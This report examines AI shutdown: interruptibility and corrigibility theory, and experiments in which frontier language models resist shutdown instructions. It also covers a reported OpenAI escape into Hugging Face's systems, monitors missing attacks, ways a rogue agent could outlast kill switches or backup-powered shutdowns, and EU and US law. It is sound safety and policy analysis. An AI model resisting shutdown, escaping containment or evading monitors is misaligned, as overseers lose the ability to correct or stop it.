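The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a robot enters a corridor where going on is worth 10 and halting is worth 0, and an operator halts it half the time. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and let entering the corridor bring no immediate reward. Q-learning values entering at 10, because going on is still the best next action even when the operator prevents it. Sarsa averages the two outcomes to get 5. If a detour is worth 7, the Sarsa robot learns to take the detour and avoid the operator, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor.

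Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with one change: its update must use the action it would have chosen instead of the action the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action, can also be made safely interruptible. This is a large gap because developers often use these methods to train language models.

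In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two programs in a tiny simulated warehouse. One learned from its own actual behaviour, as Sarsa does, and it learned to avoid interruption. The other, based on Q-learning, was indifferent to interruption, but this result depended on a small change to how the program recorded interrupted moves. Choosing the right family of learning rule is therefore not enough to make a program indifferent to interruption.

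In a fleet, one robot can also learn from another's interruptions. If a worker often halts one robot in an aisle, the robot behind it may learn to avoid that aisle. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to this case and finds that it helps if robots can recognise interruptions and exclude them from their training data.

Safe interruptibility prevents interruptions from distorting what a system learns through reward. This is a narrower problem than the name suggests, because a language model can also learn about off switches from reading, before anyone has interrupted it.

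### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no incentive to resist correction. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems.

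For a system with a shutdown button, they turned this into five criteria for the goal it should have:

1. The system has an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
4. It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

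Rewarding a system for shutting down when told to can give it a reason to influence whether people press the off switch. If the reward is smaller than what the system expects from carrying on, it has a reason to stop them, and if the reward is larger, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

A technique called utility indifference tries to give the system the same expected utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. When somebody presses the button, the system receives compensation equal to the utility it would have expected if nobody had. Soares and colleagues show that this removes the simplest incentives to manipulate the button but creates a new one. Suppose the system gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails,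 the button stays unpressed only on heads, where the system gets 10. The compensation is therefore also 10, so the system gets 10 whichever way the coin lands. This gives it a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever there is bad news, which violates the third criterion.

The technique also fails the fourth. Suppose the system writes software for construction machines. It would not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make those machines obey the shutdown button, because the compensation cancels any loss it would incur if they failed to stop.

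Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button is no better, because the system then has a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

The fourth and fifth criteria conflict, because making every new machine stoppable takes time away from the normal goal, and nobody has said how much time is right. The first criterion depends on "shut down" having a clear meaning. A system running heavy machinery on a building site might endanger people by letting go of everything at once, as might a humanoid robot that cuts power to its legs.

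Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, reject the third criterion and propose a system whose final goal is to be off. If it learned to escape human control, it would use that ability to shut itself down instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such a system might threaten people until they switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is manageable. Their proposal is most attractive when the system can easily reach its own switch, but the system then needs a reason to do useful work first.

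### Thornley's theorems and proposal

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reduces the task to three requirements. The system should shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems showing that systems with fairly ordinary preferences will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so requires a sacrifice.

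The first theorem rests on six conditions. Most require the system's preferences to be consistent and its plans to take account of its own later choices. The last requires the system to care only about results, and not about tampering with the button in itself. A system that meets all six conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects afterward.

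*The shutdown problem* also shows that more patient systems will give up more reward to control the shutdown button. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit of reward each day while it runs. If each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's, its future rewards are worth 1 unit today, and it would give up at most that much to avoid being switched off now. If each day's reward counts 99% as much, they are worth 99 units. Patience is useful for long projects, so developers can't simply train it away.

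Thorstad objects to the last condition. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street, and still prefer to drop it when its owner says so. A request to shut down can change a system's preferences in the same way, because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning. A system that respects people's wishes would also distinguish between obeying a request and ignoring it, even if everything afterwards were the same. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict disaster. But it helps only if training has produced a system that cares enough about such requests, and the theorem's warning still applies if it hasn't.

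Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing the preference by training systems to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The warehouse robot would prefer eight deliveries to seven in an eight-hour run, but would have no preference between any eight-hour run and any twelve-hour run.

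Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the robot were indifferent between the two runs, adding one delivery to the longer run would make it prefer that run, giving it a reason to delay its shutdown. A robot with no preference would still have none after the delivery was added. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent ignores how likely each length is when it chooses, so it won't give anything up to make a long run more likely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety requires both gaps in a system's preferences and uncertainty about human wishes.

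In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained programs this way in small grid worlds. The programs collect coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. After training, they chose almost evenly between short and long games and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes programs less productive. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary program always takes the long game and collects 100. A neutral program takes each half the time and averages 50.5. The measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the program only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. The loss is real, but part of it comes from meeting the owner's request for a machine that doesn't work to extend its own running time. A more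 serious problem is that success in a grid world is weak evidence about models that run robots or write software.

### Experiments on current models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to, and the rate depended on the wording and position of the instruction. Palisade Research, which ran that study, has also reported a small demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes resisted shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study from two University of California campuses in which all seven models tested acted to keep another model running when their assigned task would have shut it down.

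The instrumental argument fits the first study well, since the models had unfinished tasks, but not the last one, where finishing the task required the shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a human reluctance to harm others from their training data. If so, removing a system's incentive to protect its own task would not be enough.

### Are unclear instructions to blame?

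Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, proposed a simpler explanation for the results of Palisade's test. The models had been told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated that complying with the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

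This is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation, but much weaker evidence against the instrumental argument, which doesn't depend on such a drive. A model that keeps running because it prioritizes its task is behaving as we would expect if that argument were correct.

The runs with explicit instructions partly support the explanation. According to Thorstad's account of the study by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they weren't told to allow it. An instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over everything else. Models were also less likely to obey when the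 instruction was in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message, which clarity alone doesn't explain.

Thorstad fairly points out that this was one kind of task, that nothing harmful depended on it, and that most of the trouble with explicit instructions came from one model. But a person who needs to stop a machine quickly may not have time to find the wording that works.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and better test of the explanation. The experiment inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and asked seven recent models to respond. It used six kinds of request, including a plain order to stop and a notice of an emergency elsewhere, at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 trials across the seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

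With that check available, models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the source of the recordings. In separate runs without the check, the failure rate rose for every model on at least one set of tasks. The researchers also hid false stop requests, which the models were supposed to ignore, in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for tasks that the models perform by typing commands to a computer.

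| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

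Much apparent resistance therefore seems to be doubt about who sent the request. This doubt is often reasonable, because an attacker could easily use prompt injection to halt a model that obeys every stop message. Fable 5 rarely complied with false requests, but without a signature it also failed to comply with nearly a quarter of the real ones. When a signature was available, it complied with every real request in these tasks.

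Doubt doesn't explain every failure. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed it was genuine. Across the three sets of recordings, failures of this kind made up roughly 0.2% to 0.9% of all requests. Even when the order to stop was plain, Qwen failed to comply 18.2% of the time in the developers' sessions. A second model classified the reasons given for the failures in those sessions, and the most common, at 26%, was that the task came first. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, but this one matches the instrumental argument.

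The best models' low failure rates are encouraging and count against the idea that any capable system will resist a stop. But a failure rate of 0.3% would still mean about 30 failures in 10,000 requests. Biyani and colleagues also tested only whether models comply with a stop request once it arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests covered only software work and assigned goals. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Other models, acting as judges, found the developers' sessions much harder to identify as tests than the benchmark tasks, but could still distinguish them from real use to some extent.

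On a robot, the physical emergency brake that Barez recommends would cut the motor circuit, making it much less important whether the model accepts being switched off, but a model running as many copies in data centres has no single circuit to cut.

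## Can an AI model running in data centres be shut down?

There is no single off switch for an AI model, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users runs copies of the model on many servers, often in several countries, and each copy answers a share of the requests. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also host other developers' models, and some customers run licensed models on hardware they own or rent. Stolen or openly released weights may be running on machines the developer doesn't know about.

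A complete shutdown is difficult when a model has many copies, even if the developer knows about all of them. If a developer sends a stop command to 1,000 copies, and each command independently has a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all the copies stop is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Stopping 999 copies is nearly as good as stopping them all when the model has an ordinary fault, but if the model is an agent that can copy itself, the one still running may be able to replace the others.

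How hard it is to shut down an AI model depends on how far it has spread. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, calls a local cutoff "technically trivial" and a worldwide one almost impossible (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

### Seven places to stop a model

In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. *AI Kill Switches* divides possible shutdowns into levels. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations that have technical control and can carry out an order. An intervention owner may not be the company that developed the model.

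For a commercial model, there are roughly seven levels.

| Level | Who holds the control | A narrow stop | What else a broad stop affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Company that provides the service | One session or user | Everyone who shares a company account |
| Application | Company that built the app or agent | One agent or one of its tools | All the application's users |
| Model service | Developer or cloud provider | One version of the model | Every product that relies on the model |
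| Network | Cloud provider, internet carrier or data centre operator | One internet address | Other services on the same connections |
| Chip | Owner or operator of the server | One chip | Other work on the same hardware |
| Building | Data centre operator | One rack of servers | Every tenant, including those not using AI |
| Power supply | Utility or grid operator | One building's supply | Possibly other customers on the same part of the grid |

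Intervening nearer the hardware isn't always more disruptive. Disconnecting one chip may go unnoticed, while withdrawing a popular model stops thousands of products that rely on it, even though every data centre stays on. Feldgoise and colleagues make the same point about the network, where an operator can block one address or cut the links between many.

Some companies already sell controls for the upper levels. MuleSoft, which belongs to the software company Salesforce, offers a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, the company says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. However, blocking credentials works only if someone knows which ones the agent has.

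### A criminal customer and a hidden agent

If a criminal uses an ordinary paid chatbot account to plan thefts, the provider can close the account without disturbing anyone else, because it knows the account, the internet address and probably the payment card. If the criminal comes back under another name, the provider can block the address or refuse a whole class of requests. Feldgoise and colleagues list address filtering, limits on access to the model and disconnecting chips among the possible responses to such a person. Disconnecting chips would rarely be necessary, since the criminal does not control the servers.

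If an agent has left its test environment and is running without its operator's knowledge, there may be no account to close, and the agent may hold passwords that nobody has listed. Feldgoise and colleagues expect this case to require both broader stops and more coordination.

The least disruptive response is probably to cut the affected servers off from the network while leaving them switched on. This limits the harm the agent can do elsewhere and preserves records in the servers' memory that a power cut would erase. Staff can then cancel the agent's known credentials, end its processes and search for copies. If they can't tell which servers it is using, they may have to isolate a whole group of servers, which would also cut off legitimate work running on them.

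Trying the narrowest stop first isn't always best. Let *c* be the harm from a narrow stop, *C* the harm from a broad one, and *p* the chance that the narrow stop works. Let *D* be the extra damage the incident does while staff discover that the narrow stop has failed. If the broad stop is certain to work, starting with the narrow one is better when

*pC* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

For the criminal, suppose *p* is 0.9, *c* is 1, *C* is 1,000 and *D* is 100. The left side is 900 and the right side is 11, so closing the account comes first. For the hidden agent, suppose a narrow stop has only a 10% chance of working, and *D* is 5,000 because the delay might let the agent spread. The left side is 100 and the right side is 4,501, which favours the broad stop. Responders won't know these numbers precisely, but they can ask how likely a narrow stop is to work and how much harm a failed attempt would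 cause.

They also need to know where the incident is coming from, who owns the relevant control, how to reach that owner, and how to check that the stop worked. A company can settle most of the contact details before an incident.

### How OpenAI noticed its escaped models

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate consequences were limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

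Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, nearly eight weeks before the July alert, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand its significance. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models were running on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could stop the tests and lock away the main model's weights once it understood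 the problem. But it lacked a reliable way to get a warning to someone who would act on it.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and restricted their internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company paused training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

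The most useful change is that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. A manager therefore can't keep an expensive run going just because the evidence is unclear. Fortune reports that the alert should arrive within 30 minutes of detection, so a pause could take an hour. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would complete 360 actions in that time. OpenAI's eventual aim is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

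OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. The monitoring may do less well in the next incident, because the company improved it using what it had learned from this one. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what is driving its behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitors failed to catch 20 of 40 simulated attacks in any of ten trials, and caught only eight in all ten.

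### The Brown University ladder

If the operator doesn't stop a dangerous agent, somebody else has to. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, asked whether US authorities could do it by cutting the electricity. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer or the company using the model detects the problem. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
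2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects it from the network and cancels its credentials. The agent may have credentials that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on other people's hardware.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the building. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. Authorities compel internet carriers and others to disconnect it. One missed connection could be enough to defeat this, and the legal powers are untested or poorly suited to the job.
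6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the power. Backup power may keep the building running, or the agent may have computing resources abroad.

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. It becomes relevant if the developer won't or can't act, has lost control of its own monitoring and credentials, or can't get people to agree quickly that the situation is serious enough. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures aren't independent, because a capable system could cause several at once by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible.

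The main example is a moderately capable system on hardware that people can identify. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a data centre that rents space to several companies. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its servers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

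The moderate case is a better test of the law than a threat to civilisation, because officials facing such a threat might ignore legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly in the moderate case. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency. The rules also weren't written for a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away.

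The realistic way to make an unwilling data centre operator shut down an agent is through a court order, but the process might give the agent enough time to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard cutting grid power as a weak last resort. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. The US kill switch bill, for example, would have companies disable or throttle their systems without a physical switch, according to DW.

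The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent may be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where developers train leading models.

The paper covers only US authority over sites that run leading US models. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly establish itself elsewhere, though it acknowledges that some agents seem able to. If an agent can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. The paper reaches a pessimistic conclusion even without considering this harder case.

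### Why data centres keep running without the grid

Data centre engineers have spent years making sure that a power cut doesn't stop the computers. When the grid supply fails, a switch operates in less than one cycle of the alternating current, which lasts about 17 thousandths of a second in the US. Batteries then keep the computers running without interruption while the generators start, as an electrical designer describes in Power Magazine.

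Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had several large transfers to backup power. Data centres there used backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

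The largest transfer of demand to backup power on the regional grid came on 22 July 2026, after a fault on a high-voltage line. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a report for the grid operator PJM, put the transfer at about 3,800 megawatts. The event is strong evidence that cutting the grid supply alone would leave many of the computers on, although nobody was trying to shut down an AI model.

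The incident also showed a danger to other electricity customers. According to PJM, the first data centres to disconnect had been drawing 2,970 megawatts, and their sudden departure raised the voltage, causing a second group to disconnect. An official who ordered several large sites off the grid at once could cause a similar disturbance, so the grid operator would need time to prepare.

Even a short period on backup power could be long enough to copy the model elsewhere. Copying a model with a trillion weights at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes, as calculated earlier for stolen weights. A site with 24 hours of generator fuel could run for more than 40 times that long. Whoever cuts the power therefore also has to cut the network connections and stop the generators. Stopping the generators normally requires the data centre operator's cooperation or physical access to the site.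 Anyone with either can probably switch off the right servers directly, which would be faster and would leave the other tenants' servers running.

Some planned data centres will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that would use on-site generation as their main power supply, with a total announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Some may not be built, and New Mexico's top land official has already rejected a gas pipeline for one large campus. To cut power to sites like these, officials would have to interrupt the fuel supply or shut down the generators.

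Electricity controls may be more useful before an emergency than during one. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that these controls are most relevant to large, concentrated and visible facilities that need permission to operate. A regulator could require an operator to install a tested shutdown procedure before connecting a new site. This would help much less with a small group of rented servers, such as the one the agent in the Brown example runs on.

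### Switches built into chips

A switch inside the chip could work even if the building's owner refused to cooperate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US research organisation, proposed AI chips that would stop working if a licensing authority did not renew their licences. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall about a similar idea, in which every data centre chip must receive an authorised message each minute to keep running.

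The main attraction of chip licensing is that it could stop a stolen model, which its developer can't switch off. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and a chip licence would work whichever company trained it and however the thief had altered its weights. Licensing could also work in a data centre abroad, provided the chips there had the licensing function. CNAS acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against sophisticated attacks. Countries would also have to coordinate so that all leading AI chips included it. Even then, chips already in use would remain outside the system until their owners replaced them.

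Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected building kill switches into chips in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a permanent control built into a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that was designed to let the authorities read users' communications. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia accepts software that lets owners monitor or disable their own equipment, as with a lost phone, as long as the owner knows about it and consents.

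Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could switch off, but its security argument is still sound. An attacker might be able to keep forbidden chips running by stealing the licensing authority's secret key, or could stop legitimate chips by blocking the authority's messages. The comparison with the Clipper chip is less convincing on privacy, because a licence doesn't have to reveal what a chip is computing.

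An optional control doesn't give supporters what they want, however, because an owner who intends to keep a dangerous system running can turn the control off, and an agent that has taken over the owner's software might do the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone other than the owner should be able to stop a chip.

With one-minute licences, refusing to renew would stop a chip within a minute, but a two-minute failure of the licensing service would stop every chip that relied on it. With weekly licences, chips would keep running through that failure, but a dangerous system could also keep running for up to seven days. Designers could reduce the damage from a stolen key by using separate keys for different regions, or by requiring several organisations to approve an order. Either precaution would make a legitimate shutdown slower or less certain.

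The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that compulsory kill switches of any kind, not only those in chips, would be dangerous in themselves. That claim is too broad, because a company can already stop its own model, and a tested procedure for doing so adds little risk. A single control over everyone's chips would be a far more valuable target than one company's shutdown procedure. Separate controls for each company's servers would each stop fewer systems, but a mistake or theft would also do less damage.

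### Hospitals that lose a service

If a hospital uses a cloud model to summarise patients' records or help prioritise scans, shutting the model down affects patients even if the hospital had nothing to do with the incident. Shutting down a whole data centre could also disable record systems that don't use AI. A fleet of robots might lose its planner in the middle of a job.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives some idea of the harm that losing an AI service could cause. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Tully and colleagues detected service disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Losing an AI service would probably do less damage today, because the update crashed the computers themselves, but the damage would grow as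 hospitals came to rely on such services for urgent work.

This dependence also makes companies slower to act. Vermeer told Hall that incentives don't favour using a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because shutting down a system disrupts operations and can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School wants companies to decide in advance how they will respond. Such a plan could name who may order a shutdown and which customers need a warning.

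Providers can often restrict a service before stopping it. If an agent is misusing its tools, the provider might block it from sending messages or changing files but let it keep answering questions. If the fault is in one version of a model, hospitals could switch to an older version or a competitor's. Switching works only if they have tested the replacement, and it doesn't help if both models have the same fault or run in the same building.

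Exempting hospitals from a shutdown would protect patients in many cases, but it could also keep the agent running. In the Brown example, the agent already has access to hospital systems, so it might use an exempt connection. A safer arrangement is a small, separate service for urgent medical work, with its own credentials and no connection to the affected servers. Hospitals would still need staff who can work without this service, and they can test this by switching it off for an hour on a quiet day.

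## What does the law require, and who may order a shutdown?

A company that can shut down its model may choose not to, because a shutdown costs money and disrupts its customers. Someone else then needs the legal power to force a shutdown. The European Union has detailed rules on keeping AI systems and robots under control, but most do not apply yet. In the United States, Congress is considering a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown.

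### European duties and when they start

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by how risky their use is. The Machinery Regulation covers the physical safety of machines, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital parts, including robot vacuums and software. The table shows the state of the law in December 2026.

| Law | What applies now | What starts later |
|---|---|---|
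| AI Act | Bans on certain uses, and duties for developers of general-purpose models | Articles 14 and 15, on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses named in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation | The older Machinery Directive, until the new rules replace it | The new safety requirements, on 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 | Most other duties, on 11 December 2027 |

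Articles 14 and 15 were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to the later dates, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers have to catch faults, so a company could provide a good stop button and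 a trained employee and still have a failure like the one in Tempe.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The maker must also reduce the risk that a system that keeps learning after release will train on its own biased outputs. The article requires appropriate protection rather than immunity, which is realistic because nobody can prove that a model has no backdoors.

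Many systems fall outside both articles. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent is usually not a high-risk system, even if it runs on a very capable model. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research before a product reaches the market. Cars and aircraft mainly fall under their own safety laws. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

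The May agreement also exempts machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and lets the European Commission add AI rules under the Machinery Regulation instead. The Machinery Regulation is therefore the more important law for the maker of the warehouse robot.

### What a robot's maker will have to do

From January 2027, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on, protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption, and make the machine record evidence of any intervention in that software. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A Unitree robot that let a hijacker switch off its collision detection would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

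The regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change as the machine learns. Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must record data about them, and the maker must keep that data for a year. If a learned component performs a safety function, an outside body must generally assess it before sale.

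These requirements suit a robot that works in one aisle better than one that takes any order in everyday language. The maker of a general-purpose robot may struggle to define its task narrowly enough for the limit to restrict it much. The regulation also excludes road vehicles and aircraft. It excludes many household appliances, which can include robot vacuums, and machines designed specifically for military or police use, which can include police robot dogs.

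The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of that gap. From December 2027, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorised access, limit the data they collect and provide security updates. A cloud service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to function and the maker is responsible for it, so the rules would cover the kind of permission fault that exposed Shark and DJI vacuums. The support period must normally be at least five years and reflect how long people can expect to use the product.

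Makers already have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This applies even to products sold before the other duties start. The act doesn't cover medical devices, most road vehicles or products made exclusively for defence or national security. It also doesn't cover online services that aren't part of a product, such as a chatbot used only through a website.

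### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it.

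This power covers models that Articles 14 and 15 don't, but it resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Act sets no deadline in hours for stopping a model. A recall also can't retrieve copies that the developer no longer controls.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. For the bill to apply, the company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million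 from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Personal, academic and other non-commercial use is exempt.

DHS would have 90 days after the bill became law to make rules requiring these companies to keep four abilities:

- stopping the model from producing outputs
- ending users' access to it
- suspending particular accounts or patterns of use
- shutting the system down

When writing the rules, DHS would have to consider milder steps, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The same deadline would apply to updated definitions of the covered companies and systems, which DHS would then review every year. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), DHS's cybersecurity agency,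 CISA, would do the detailed work.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither would have to agree. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds, all outside structured testing:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
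2. The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill treats as loss of control.

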